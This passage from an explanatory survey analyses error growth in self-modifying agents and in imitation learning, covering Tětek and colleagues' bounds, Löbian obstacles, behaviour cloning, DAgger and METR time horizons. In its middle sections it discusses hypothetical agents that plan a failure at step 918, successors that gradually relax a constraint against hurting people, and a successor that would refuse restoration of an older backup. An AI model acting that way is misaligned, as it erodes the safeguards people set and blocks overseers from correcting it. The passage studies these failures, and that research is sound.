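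In the one-line model e(t+1) = a·e(t) + d, this bound has an amplification factor of a = 1/γ and no fresh error (d = 0). With γ = 0.99, it grows by about 1% per step and doubles every 69 steps. It starts at 0.01, rises to 0.2 by step 300, passes 2 near step 528, is at 11 by step 700 and reaches its maximum of 100 near step 917. Making the first choice a thousand times more accurate delays the maximum by only 687 steps. Heavier discounting makes the bound grow faster. With γ = 0.9 and the same ε, it reaches its maximum of 10 near step 67.

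Tětek and colleagues also constructed an agent that comes within a factor of γ of the bound. It has two actions, with utilities 1 and 0, and each of its policies is followed by the next in a fixed series. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the first 917 policies choose the action with utility 1 and all later ones choose the action with utility 0. Measured from the start, the lost utility is 0.99⁹¹⁷ × 100 ≈ 0.0099, which is less than ε, so the agent counts as an ε-optimizer even though it gets no utility from step 918 on.

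At step 528 this agent has not yet made a bad move in the world, but its expected loss from there is already about 2. The loss grows because the bad period is getting closer, and no mistake has to cause another. In the Bessel recurrence, by contrast, each step multiplies an existing error. In workshop slides on the result, Tětek and colleagues name exponential discounting as "the culprit". The agent's own measure at the start gives the late loss almost no weight, as with the spoiled step 50 in the earlier example.

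Restoring an old version can undo the damage. If someone reinstalled the first policy at step 918, the agent would make another 917 good moves. More generally, wherever the first policy is still an ε-optimizer, going back to it loses at most ε and can gain much more.

The bound applies to the average over what the agent may observe, so a particular run can go wrong much sooner. Suppose that the first observation is an unusual one with probability ε(1 − γ), or one in ten thousand in the example. The agent can name a policy that fails completely after that observation. This costs only 0.0099 on average, but in the unlucky case the agent loses all 100 from the second step onward. (The paper's wording has the agent fail after the common observation, which would cost far more than ε.)

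Tětek and colleagues put the loss for an agent that cannot modify itself at no more than ε at every step. They assume that this agent's choices are within ε of the best in every situation, but they require the self-modifying agent to meet that standard only at the start.

### Perfect choices from wrong information

A misaligned, ignorant or impatient agent acts optimally by its own measure. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues therefore applies to it, with its wrong information in place of the truth, and shows that it never chooses a successor that would do worse by that measure. Self-modification doesn't make the flaw grow, so we only need to calculate how much a constant flaw can reduce performance.

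For values and beliefs, Tětek and colleagues use a lemma about estimates. If the agent's estimate of the value of every policy is off by at most η in every situation, the policy it chooses is at most 2η worse than the best. The reason is a chain of three inequalities:

true value of the best policy − η ≤ estimated value of the best policy ≤ estimated value of the chosen policy ≤ true value of the chosen policy + η

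For example, if one plan is worth 10 and another 8, and η = 1, the agent may estimate both at 9 and choose the worse one.

A misaligned agent misjudges the utility of each step by at most ε. With discounting, these errors add up to at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 1 in the example, so the agent loses at most twice that, or 2. The loss can reach this bound if one action has a true utility of 1, another has 0.98, and the agent assigns 0.99 to both. The agent may then always take the second action and lose 0.02 per step, for a discounted total of 2.

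Making the errors random helps less here than in a long sum. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent whose utility function is too high or too low by ε, at random and independently in each situation. In an environment with the same two actions, the agent still loses 0.5 on average, a quarter of the worst case. A wrong comparison between two actions can only lose utility, so losses in different situations don't cancel the way rounding errors with opposite signs do in a sum.

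A wrong belief has a larger effect because its error compounds within a single forecast. If every predicted probability is off by up to 1%, the chance that the forecast has diverged from actual events after n steps can be as high as 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches one half after 69 steps. This bound grows with the number of steps the agent looks ahead, but it is the same at every t because the agent starts each new forecast from what has actually happened.

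The ignorant agent in the example can lose at most 99.5 of the possible 100. Tětek and colleagues construct a case in which the agent loses about two thirds of this maximum. The agent receives a utility of 1 per step until the first bad observation and nothing after it. One action is safe, and the other has a 2% chance per step of bringing a bad observation. The agent believes that both carry a 1% risk, so it may always take the risky one. It then collects about 34 on average instead of 100, a loss of 66. (The paper prints the inequality that compares this loss with the bound the wrong way round, but 66 is indeed more than half of 99.5.) If the errors in the agent's probabilities are random, the average loss in a similar construction is still at least 11.

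For very small errors, the bound on the loss is 2/(1 − γ) = 200 times the error in the utility function, but 2γ/(1 − γ)² = 19,800 times the error in the beliefs. The bound for wrong values is about 2 when ε is 0.01, but ε would have to be 0.0001 for the bound for wrong beliefs to be that low.

These multipliers resemble condition numbers, with ε as the backward error, because an agent with wrong information finds the exact answer to a slightly wrong problem. By contrast, the behaviour of the agent that fails from step 918 on would be optimal only for a utility function that differs from the true one by at least 0.5, half of the scale. The bound for wrong values does not cover this agent because its backward error is large, even though its forward error at the start is tiny.

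### Impatience and a missing minus sign

For the impatient agent, Tětek and colleagues looked for the choice between two futures in which a wrong discount factor does the most harm. Suppose the agent uses γ = 0.9 and the correct factor is 0.99. One future brings a utility of 1 for six steps, 0.18 in the seventh and nothing afterwards. The other brings nothing for seven steps and then 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, both are worth 4.78, so the agent may take the first. With the correct factor, the first is worth 6.0 and the second 93.2, so choosing the first loses 87.2.

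In general, let k be −1/lg γ rounded up, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. Before rounding, this is the number of steps after which the agent's weight on the future has halved, or 6.6 for γ = 0.9. With G for the correct factor, the exact bound in Theorem 13 is

(G^k + G^(k−1) − 1)/(1 − G) − G^(k−1)·(γ^k + γ^(k−1) − 1)/(γ^(k−1)·(1 − γ))

For γ close to 1, the second part is small and k is nearly −1/lg γ, which gives the shorter formula in the table. Tětek and colleagues print the exponent in that formula as 1/lg γ, without the minus sign. Their version gives a loss of 114 in the example, although the maximum is 100, and a loss of 300 for an agent with exactly the right discount factor of 0.99. With the minus sign, the formula gives the correct losses of 87.2 and 0.

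### All four flaws together

For an agent with every flaw at once, Theorem 14 bounds the expected loss at step t by the sum of the four separate bounds. The proof starts with a perfect agent and adds one flaw at a time, so the total loss is at most the sum of the losses from each addition. Only the optimization term changes with t, and it equals ε for an agent that cannot modify itself.

If γ is at least ½, some agent loses at least an eighth of the sum, so the bound is not far from the real worst case. The bound can be slightly too low if the agent also has the wrong discount factor, because three of the terms discount losses by γ while the impatience term uses G, which gives more weight to losses in the distant future. Doubling the three terms always corrects this.

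Tětek and colleagues note that changing the agent's discount factor can improve the combined guarantee. Suppose the correct factor is 0.99 and the agent has errors of 0.01 in both its values and its beliefs. With the correct factor, the bounds add up to 101.5, which guarantees nothing. With a factor of 0.975, the terms are 0.8 for values, 22.4 for beliefs and 51.9 for impatience, or about 75 in total. The total stays below 100 even if the first two terms are doubled. Impatience helps because the agent relies less on its long-range predictions, which are the least reliable. But if the agent's choices are also slightly worse than the best, the term for that error grows faster with the lower discount factor. Starting from 0.01, it reaches its maximum near step 329 instead of step 917.

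## What the classification rests on

The bound for slightly worse choices grows by a factor of 1/γ per step, so it resembles a numerical instability. But for the agent that fails after 917 good moves, the loss grows only because the failure gets closer. The present value of a bill rises in the same way as its due date approaches, even though the amount owed stays the same.

### A loss that comes nearer

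One test for instability is to change the starting point slightly and see whether the difference grows. If the agent starts with the second policy in its series instead of the first, it fails one step earlier, but the two runs stay one policy apart, so the amplification factor is 1. In the Bessel recurrence, a starting difference of 5×10⁻¹¹ grows to 0.007 within nine steps.

The theorem also covers agents whose mistakes do compound. Suppose an agent loses 0.00005 of utility at the first step, and this loss grows by 0.5% per step. The agent reaches complete failure shortly before step 2,000. Its total loss, discounted to the start, is just under 0.01, so it is also an ε-optimizer. The theorem limits only this discounted total and permits any pattern of losses within it. An agent that is accurate at the start can therefore still have large losses later, but the theorem does not imply that small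 mistakes cause bigger ones.

Tětek and colleagues can reply that the growth is still real for the people who depend on the agent later. They use the loss from step t onward as a proxy for how misaligned the agent is at that step. Someone who takes over the agent at step 528 faces an expected loss of 2, however well it has behaved so far. They also say that not every such agent will do this badly, and that they study the worst case because they want guarantees. The distinction matters because making each step less sensitive to earlier mistakes will help if mistakes multiply, but if the failure is already part of the plan, someone has to find it there.

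### Accurate backwards, loose forwards

At the start, the agent gives a loss at step t a weight of γ^(t−1), so it can tolerate a loss of ε/γ^(t−1) there. The same factor appears in the standard equation for planning, where V(t) is the value from step t onward:

V(t) = u(t) + γ·V(t+1)

An agent that plans starts from an estimate of the distant future and works backwards, and each step back multiplies the error in that estimate by γ. Suppose the true value at step 918 is 100 and the agent guesses 0. With γ = 0.99, this enormous error shrinks to 0.0099 by the time the calculation reaches step 1. Running the equation forwards means dividing by γ:

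V(t+1) = (V(t) − u(t))/γ

Now an error of 0.01 at step 1 becomes an error of about 100 at step 918. The Bessel recurrence is likewise accurate in one direction and useless in the other. This parallel is an interpretation of the theorem, not a published result. It is also limited, because Gautschi's program had to compute each value from the ones before it, whereas a successor can ignore the first agent's estimate and plan backwards from its own situation. Only the guarantee has to be carried forwards from step 1. Distant errors hardly affect V(1), so V(1) is easy to get right, but for the same reason we can infer very little about step 918 from an accurate V(1).

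If the discount factor expresses what people really want, this growth is not a problem, because the loss that counts stays at ε. Tětek and colleagues consider it serious when people care about the long run and the agent discounts only because planning further ahead would take too much computation. Developers could then drop discounting and give the agent a fixed number of steps that all count equally. With γ = 1, the argument in the proof gives a loss of at most ε from every step onward, so the growth disappears. Tětek and colleagues leave this case for future work. The agent would have to perform much better, though. To keep its total loss below 0.01 over 1,000 steps, it must lose less than 0.00001 per step on average, including the distant steps that are hardest to plan.

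Exponential discounting, they note, is the only kind that treats all times alike and keeps preferences consistent over time. An agent that discounted differently could come to disagree with its own earlier plans, which would give it a new reason to restrict what its successors can do.

### One standard for every version

Tětek and colleagues require a self-modifying agent to keep its expected loss within ε only at the start. If every successor also had to meet this limit in its own situation, the loss would never exceed ε. The agent that fails at step 918 would break this stricter rule immediately, because its second policy has an expected loss of 0.01004, above the permitted 0.01, even though the agent still makes 916 good moves before it fails.

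The late failure can also happen without self-modification. A single fixed policy can count steps, choose the good action 917 times and then switch to the bad one. Its loss, measured from the start, is also less than 0.01. The contrast between agents that can modify themselves and agents that can't therefore comes largely from judging them by different standards.

There is a good reason for the difference, however. If an agent uses the same decision procedure throughout, its developers can study it once and reasonably expect it to be about as accurate at step 918 as at step 1. An agent that modifies itself may have replaced the procedure by then, so someone has to establish the accuracy of each new version.

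Even a crude check would help in the example. An inspector who could see only losses above 1, a hundred times the permitted amount, would reject the agent at step 460, 458 steps before its first bad move. But the inspector would have to examine what the agent is going to do, because watching its behaviour would reveal nothing until step 918.

Small losses can still add up under the stricter rule. An agent that loses 0.0001 at every step has a discounted loss of 0.01 from each step onward, so it always passes. After 10,000 steps, it has lost one unit of undiscounted utility, and the total keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps, like a sum of rounding errors that all have the same sign.

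### What stays small by assumption

The bounds for wrong values and wrong beliefs can stay the same at every step because Tětek and colleagues assume that these errors are at most ε after every possible history, including unforeseen ones. A small average error would not be enough, since an optimizer tends to seek out the situations it overrates. Tětek and colleagues add that the analysis would be quite different for errors that are usually negligible but vary widely.

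The model allows some learning, because the agent's predictions can depend on everything it has observed. But every prediction, including the first, must be within ε of the truth. The agent's values never change, and it judges every new policy by the utility function it had at the start.

Suppose instead that each update adds 0.01 to the error in the agent's values and removes nothing. After t updates the error is 0.01·t. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is then 2t, so after 50 updates it reaches 100 and guarantees nothing. If each update also removed a tenth of the old error, the error would settle at 0.1 and the bound at 20. The theorem holds in both cases, and which one applies depends on how the update works, for instance on whether the agent relearns from its own outputs.

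Everitt and colleagues' result partly supports the assumption. A perfect optimizer will refuse any change to its values that it foresees, so its values can drift only through changes it did not choose. The assumption is therefore more plausible for an agent that deliberately edits its own program than for a model that a company retrains.

An agent that chooses slightly badly has no such protection. It may have exactly the right values and still choose a successor that pursues something else, so an error of choice becomes an error in values. Tětek and colleagues call this the "gradual misalignment of a previously aligned agent". Their classification sorts the first agent's flaws by how much harm they can do later, but it does not follow each kind of error from one version to the next.

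In Tětek and colleagues' model, self-modification has no direct effect on the world. For real agents, self-modification is harder to separate from acting on the world. For example, an agent that corrects a file may also be changing its successor's training data. Tětek and colleagues accept that self-modification may be impossible even to define for an agent that is part of its environment.

### Agents that doubt their successors

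The ε-optimizer in the theorem does not know how unreliable it is. An agent that knew its estimate of any policy's value could be off by up to η could be more cautious. If it replaces its policy only when the new one looks better by more than 2η, the replacement cannot lower the true value. With η = 1 and a current policy that looks worth 8, it would accept a policy that looks worth 10.5 but not one that looks worth 9.5. Tětek and colleagues ask whether such an agent would be more reluctant to modify itself, but warn that within their model the knowledge might not help, because the agent's reasoning about its own errors is subject to the same errors.

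Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, expects AI agents to be much more reluctant to improve themselves, because an agent that builds a more capable successor faces the same danger as people who build a more capable AI. The successor may have different goals and be better at pursuing them. Giving it the same objective function, the formula that scores an agent during training, does not remove the danger. If that function rewards each agent only for the paper clips it makes itself, the agent and its successor become rivals.

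An agent and its successor can share an objective function and still have different goals, because training can instil goals that merely correlate with a high score. One agent may have learned to value bending metal into paper clips, and its successor may learn to value casting them. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Its training environments always had more chests than keys. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. To pass on its actual goals, an agent would first have to find them among its billions of parameters.

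In Salib's account, the outcome depends on the order in which agents acquire three abilities: seeing the risk, improving themselves and aligning a successor. An agent that can align its successors before it sees the risk never pauses. An agent that can improve itself before it sees the risk, but sees the risk before it can align a successor, improves itself for a while and then stops. Salib thinks that seeing the risk is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest. Progress should therefore level off near human ability until someone solves alignment, at least if the AIs get to decide. Joshua Gans had earlier reached a similar conclusion with an economic model. Salib notes that this model assumed an AI could improve itself only by building specialised systems for gaining power, and that it could not align them.

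The main weakness of the argument is that many improvements seem to leave an agent's goals unchanged. An agent could buy faster chips, add a search tool or improve its predictions. It could also make changes in small steps, test each one and keep backups. Salib replies that even extra speed might change an agent's priorities, just as a human mind running thousands of times faster would face different trade-offs and opportunities. A successor with new goals would also have reason not to restore a backup of the old version. Still, an agent could make many fairly safe improvements, so it seems less likely to stop improving itself completely than to avoid only some changes. The argument also covers only changes that the agent itself decides on, whereas at present companies such as Anthropic decide whether to train a successor to their models.

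Reluctance can also weaken over repeated self-modifications. The blog post *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* describes a hypothetical agent that could work faster if it relaxed one of its constraints, such as its reluctance to hurt people. The agent is confident that 95% of the constraint is still safe, so it relaxes the constraint to that level. Its successor starts from the weaker constraint and applies the same rule, which leaves 90.25% of the original. If this continues, less than half remains after fourteen rounds, although no version went beyond what it considered safe. The 95% figure is only illustrative. If every version measured the reduction against the original constraint instead of its own, the total reduction would stay at 5%.

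One commenter on the post objected that an aligned agent would itself want to prevent such drift, so developers need not solve the problem in advance. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues would indeed foresee the second reduction and refuse the first. The post's author replied that an agent of roughly human ability might well misjudge how a small change to its values would affect its later decisions. In Tětek and colleagues' model, this misjudgment would count as a bad choice, which is the kind of error that can grow, rather than a wrong belief. Beliefs in the model concern only what the agent will observe, and the agent always knows which policy each name stands for. The result that wrong beliefs do not make the loss grow therefore applies only to beliefs about the world outside the agent.

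### Approval by proof

An agent could hold every successor to the same standard by demanding a proof before handing over control. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that this runs into a theorem of logic. They study agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose the agent acts only on statements it can prove in a formal system S, and that its successor will do the same. To trust the successor's conclusions without checking each one, the agent needs to know, for every statement A:

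if S proves A, then A is true

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if A is provable in this system, then A is true" only if it can already prove A itself. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives the example of a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine cannot conclude that A is true until it has gone through the proof line by line, even given that the assistant reasons in exactly the same system.

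The agent may be able to prove in S that everything provable in some weaker system is true. Its successor must then use that weaker system and find a still weaker one for its own successor. An agent that starts with ten extra axioms, each stating that everything provable in the system below it is true, has none left after ten generations. This Löbian obstacle differs from an error that grows, since every generation may reason flawlessly. The agents lose a fixed amount of logical strength with each self-update.

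Weaver shows that letting the machine act on "S proves A" as well as on A is not enough. The machine may be able to prove that S proves A(n) for every number n, but be unable to prove that A(n) holds for every n. Weaver proposes a system with an additional notion, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. The system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and it is consistent if the original axioms are true. But it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible", so the designers would have to allow the machine to act on assertible statements. The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences that refer to themselves. The paper offers two logics that avoid this.

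Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that work with probabilities, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches theorems for agents that choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they are in. In the most realistic version, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, but this result needs strong assumptions. Each modification may change only one future choice, and the agent must estimate the value of its best future action as accurately as if it already knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They also remark that an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it never sees all the consequences, a problem illustrated by an agent that fails only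 at step 918.

An unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption about future actions. If the agent underestimates the value of its future choice by at most ε, a self-modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε, so the argument does not amplify the error. This bound covers a single decision, and such errors could still accumulate over a long series of successors. In *seeking collaborators*, Demski explains why he gave up the approach based on Löb's theorem in favour of probabilities, and thinks that theorems of this kind are still far from giving practical advice.

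Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, keeps formal proof but moves the checking outside the part of the system that changes. A person, a language model or a search program proposes a change together with a proof, and a small trusted checker accepts the change only if the proof is valid. Amin demonstrates this on an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The checker accepted a new rule by which (2 3 4) means 2 × 3 × 4, because (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result. Users trust the checker, so the changing program does not have to prove that its own reasoning is sound.

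Every accepted change must preserve exactly what the interpreter did before. There is no 5% allowance that could build up from one version to the next, so the guarantee holds after any number of changes. However, the method requires a condition stated precisely enough for a computer to check. "Existing programs still give the same results" can be stated that way, but nobody has managed it for "the successor's goals still match its users' goals".

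## Errors in choosing actions over a long task

Over a long task, one wrong action often leads to more. This differs from Tětek and colleagues' worst case, where no mistake has to cause another because the failure is already part of the plan. Suppose a program learns to steer a car by copying recordings of a careful driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings rarely show how to get back there. If the program steers slightly wrong and the car drifts toward the verge, the program gets a view of the road that wasn't in the recordings. It is then more likely to steer wrong again, which takes the car even further from the situations the program was trained on.

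In their bound for an agent that cannot modify itself, Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent's choices are nearly the best in every situation. Training usually achieves only a small average error over the situations in the training data, so how much the agent can lose over a long task depends on how it behaves in situations outside that data.

### How one mistake can ruin a run

Most of the theory comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Suppose a task has H steps, each step can add at most one unit of loss, and the learner would choose wrongly in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that the learner's total loss is then at most εH² more than the expert's, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and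 Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates the result.

The reasoning is short. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same situations as the expert, so the chance that it makes any mistake in H steps is at most εH. After that mistake we know nothing about its behaviour, and it may lose all H units:

extra loss ≤ εH × H = εH²

With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the learner can lose up to 10 of the 100 units on average, which happens if all its mistakes come at the first step. An error rate of one in a thousand, averaged over the 100 steps, then means that it errs at the first step in one run out of ten, and each of those errors loses all 100 units.

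If the risk is the same at every step, the loss is about half as large. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) adds up the losses according to when the first mistake happens. A first mistake at step t has probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and adds a loss of H − t + 1, one unit for each remaining step. For the same ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the expected loss is 4.9 units. For a task of 200 steps, it is 18.8 units, nearly four times as much.

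This looks like a numerical instability, but the amplification factor is slightly below 1. Let q be the chance that the learner has lost its way. At each step, a lost learner stays lost, and a fraction ε of the others join it:

q(t+1) = (1 − ε)·q(t) + ε

This is the one-line model with a = 0.999 and d = 0.001. The errors accumulate without multiplying, so the chance of being lost grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, and the total loss over H steps grows with H². If a lost learner can find its way back with probability 0.2 at each step, a falls to 0.799, the chance of being lost settles at 0.5%, and the expected loss over 100 steps falls from 4.9 to about 0.5.

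### What a mistake costs an expert

Recoverability, written μ, is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if an expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the example of the scanned letters, an expert can easily correct a wrong file name while the old names still exist. Once the agent has deleted the old names, even an expert may have to open every letter again.

Ross and colleagues show that if the learner errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, it loses at most μεH. In a run where the learner takes the first t steps and the expert finishes the task, letting the learner take one more step changes the loss only if it errs at that step, and then by at most μ. Going from a run by the expert alone to a run by the learner alone takes H such changes, so the losses add up to at most μεH. With ε = 0.001, H = 100 and μ = 1, this is 0.1 units instead of 10. If a single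 mistake can ruin the whole run, μ is 100 and the bound is 10 again.

But we measure ε in the expert's situations for the bound εH², and in the learner's own situations for μεH. A learner that almost never errs on the expert's recordings may still choose wrongly at every step once it has left the expert's path. It can then lose far more than 0.1 units, even if an expert could have recovered in one step, because the learner doesn't know how to recover.

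μ is small when an expert soon gets back to the situations it would have been in anyway. If the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a factor a at each step, Ross and colleagues' estimate of μ is proportional to 1/(1 − a), the same factor that sets the final error in the one-line model.

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced, teaches the learner how to recover from its errors. It first trains the learner on the expert's runs. Then the learner acts, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would take. DAgger adds these corrections to the data, retrains the learner on all the data, and repeats. In the end it keeps the version that performs best in validation. The car that drifted toward the verge gets examples of steering back. In the early rounds, the expert can also choose some of the actions, so that the learner does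 not collect corrections for situations that a better version would never reach.

Under some technical conditions, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to μH, at least one version loses no more than μεH plus a constant that does not grow with H. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on all the situations collected, so DAgger can't help if no available policy can drive well both in the lane and on the verge. Ross and colleagues found that it did better than earlier methods at steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros. DAgger needs an expert who knows the right action even in the odd situations that a poor learner gets into.

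Even these corrections do not remove the H² in every task. Rajaraman and colleagues note that a learner can solve Ross and Bagnell's example of a quadratic loss perfectly by copying a single recorded run, so the example is weak evidence on this point. They therefore constructed harder tasks. With S possible situations and N practice runs, every learner loses at least an amount proportional to S·H²/N on some task, even if it can question the expert during practice. It will sometimes reach a situation that never came up in practice and have to guess both what the expert would do and what each action leads to. A learner that knows in advance how its environment responds to each action can reduce H² to H^1.5 or less.

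### When length does not matter

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which the reward lost through behaviour cloning does not depend on H. The total reward for the task must stay within a fixed range R, however many steps the task has. The learner must use the same parameters at every step, and one of the policies it can represent must match the expert exactly. It must also train with the logarithmic loss, which language models use to train on text and which gives a penalty of log(1/p) when the learner assigns probability p to the expert's action.

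For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, with n recorded runs and M candidate policies, the loss is at most

8·R·log(2M/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates, 10,000 runs, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.014, whether the task has a hundred steps or a hundred thousand. If each step can earn one unit, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to H, so it is 1.4 units for a task of 100 steps.

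The older analysis counts wrong steps and assumes each one could ruin a different run. Foster and colleagues instead count the runs in which learner and expert disagree at any step. Since the two are in the same situations until they first disagree, the chance of a disagreement is the same along the learner's path as along the expert's. The logarithmic loss, summed over whole runs, keeps this chance below a limit that does not contain H.

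A first mistake can still ruin the run. The theorem only limits how often a first mistake happens, so if mistakes are spread evenly over the steps, the error rate per step has to be lower in longer tasks. In the one-line model, longer recordings reduce the fresh error d but do not change the amplification factor.

The result holds only under demanding conditions. If none of the available policies matches the expert, the bound can depend on H again. If the expert acts partly at random and every step can earn a reward, a learner may need a number of recordings proportional to H². In Foster and colleagues' tests, the loss did not grow with H for a simulated walking figure or for the Atari game Beamrider, but it did grow when a small language model had to close brackets in the right order. Longer strings needed a more complex expert, which was harder to copy.

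### Exponential growth in a calm environment

Foster and colleagues' proof counts any difference from the expert's action as a disagreement. A learner that picks actions from a list can often match the expert exactly, but a robot that sets the force of a motor almost never can. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if disturbances die out both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control.

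The paper's main theorem concerns learners whose response varies smoothly with the situation and is either deterministic or has the same random noise added in every situation. For any method that produces such learners, there is a task of H steps on which the loss is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a fixed ceiling. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

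The core of the proof is a pair of systems that the learner cannot tell apart. With one choice of the numbers in their construction, the state consists of two quantities, p and q, which should both be zero, and the learner sets two inputs, u and v:

System A: next p = 1.5·p + 0.75·q + u, next q = −0.75·p + v

System B: next p = −0.875·p + 0.75·q + u, next q = v

If both inputs stay at zero, every disturbance eventually dies out in both systems. In system A, this happens because a positive p lowers q, and the lower q brings p back down.

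All the relevant recordings start with p = 0. The expert cancels q by setting u = −0.75·q and v = 0, which is the right response in both systems, so the recordings from A and B look identical. They also contain nothing about how to respond to p. Suppose the learner copies u = −0.75·q and adds some response k·p of its own. The terms with q cancel, which leaves

System A: next p = (1.5 + k)·p

System B: next p = (−0.875 + k)·p

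By copying the expert, the learner has removed the link through which q limited p's growth in system A. An error in p now shrinks only if its multiplier lies between −1 and 1. The multipliers in the two systems differ by 2.375 for every k, which is more than the width of that range, so the error must grow in at least one system. Even with the best compromise, k = −0.3125, the multipliers are 1.1875 and −1.1875, and an error of 0.001 grows to nearly 1 in 40 steps.

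An expert who knows which system it is in can choose k = −1.5 or k = 0.875 and remove the error in one step. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner who knew how the environment worked could also avoid the growth. The learner therefore chooses wrong actions because it lacks this knowledge. The full proof adds a region where the learner has to estimate a complicated function from a limited number of examples, to ensure that some error in p occurs.

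Simchowitz and colleagues also trained several kinds of learner on a system built in this way and measured how far each strayed in a direction where the expert stays at zero. The error of an ordinary neural network trained by behaviour cloning compounded strongly. Sending no input or random inputs caused larger errors at first, but these did not build up, and in the end both did better than every learned policy. During training, the network's error on held-out expert data kept falling while its error in actual runs rose, so a developer who watched only the held-out data would have thought the network was improving.

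Learners outside the theorem's conditions can avoid the exponential growth. A learner with a memory can see how the system responded to its last input, work out whether it is in A or B, and choose k accordingly. In the experiments, it also helped to carry out four or eight actions in a row without new observations (action chunking), because the environment could damp errors in the meantime. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations also remove the exponential growth. However, if the environment does not damp disturbances by itself, the loss grows like 2^H on some tasks for every learner that learns only from recordings.

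It is less clear how often this happens outside specially built examples. Robot developers often say that action chunking works because it limits compounding errors. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* and found that such errors matter, but that another cause usually mattered more. Human demonstrators use their memory, for example of how long they have already waited, while many robots see only the last one or two camera frames. In a simulated furniture-assembly task, switching to an expert without memory changed the ideal number of actions per chunk much more than DAgger-style corrections did. Robots that could see enough of the past did best when they reconsidered after every action. Foster and colleagues' walking figure also had continuous actions, and its loss did not grow with H. The exponential bound therefore describes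 what can happen, but errors in these ordinary tasks did not come close to it.

### How language-model agents fail on long tasks

Simchowitz and colleagues' main theorem does not apply directly to a language-model agent, because the agent chooses its words from a finite list, partly at random, and can read what it has done so far. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't automatically carry over either, since developers also train agents by rewarding results, without an expert to copy. The evidence about these agents comes mainly from measurements.

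METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its test suite had too few tasks of that length. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported new METR results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Progress is uneven, however, and when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,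 its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time a task takes people is also an imperfect proxy for the number of steps at which an agent can fail. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes.

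### A constant failure rate and its rivals

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls like the remaining amount of a radioactive substance:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks succeeds on 81% of two-hour tasks. This is the case of the learner that never finds its way back, and Ord took the good fit to METR's data as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

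In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. A reanalysis had fitted a more flexible curve to the data, which can be written as

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports values of about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. For the same 50% horizon, the three curves give these chances of success:

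| | A tenth of the horizon | The horizon | Four times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (k = 1) | 93% | 50% | 6% |
| Agents (k = 0.6) | 84% | 50% | 20% |
| People (k = 0.37) | 74% | 50% | 31% |

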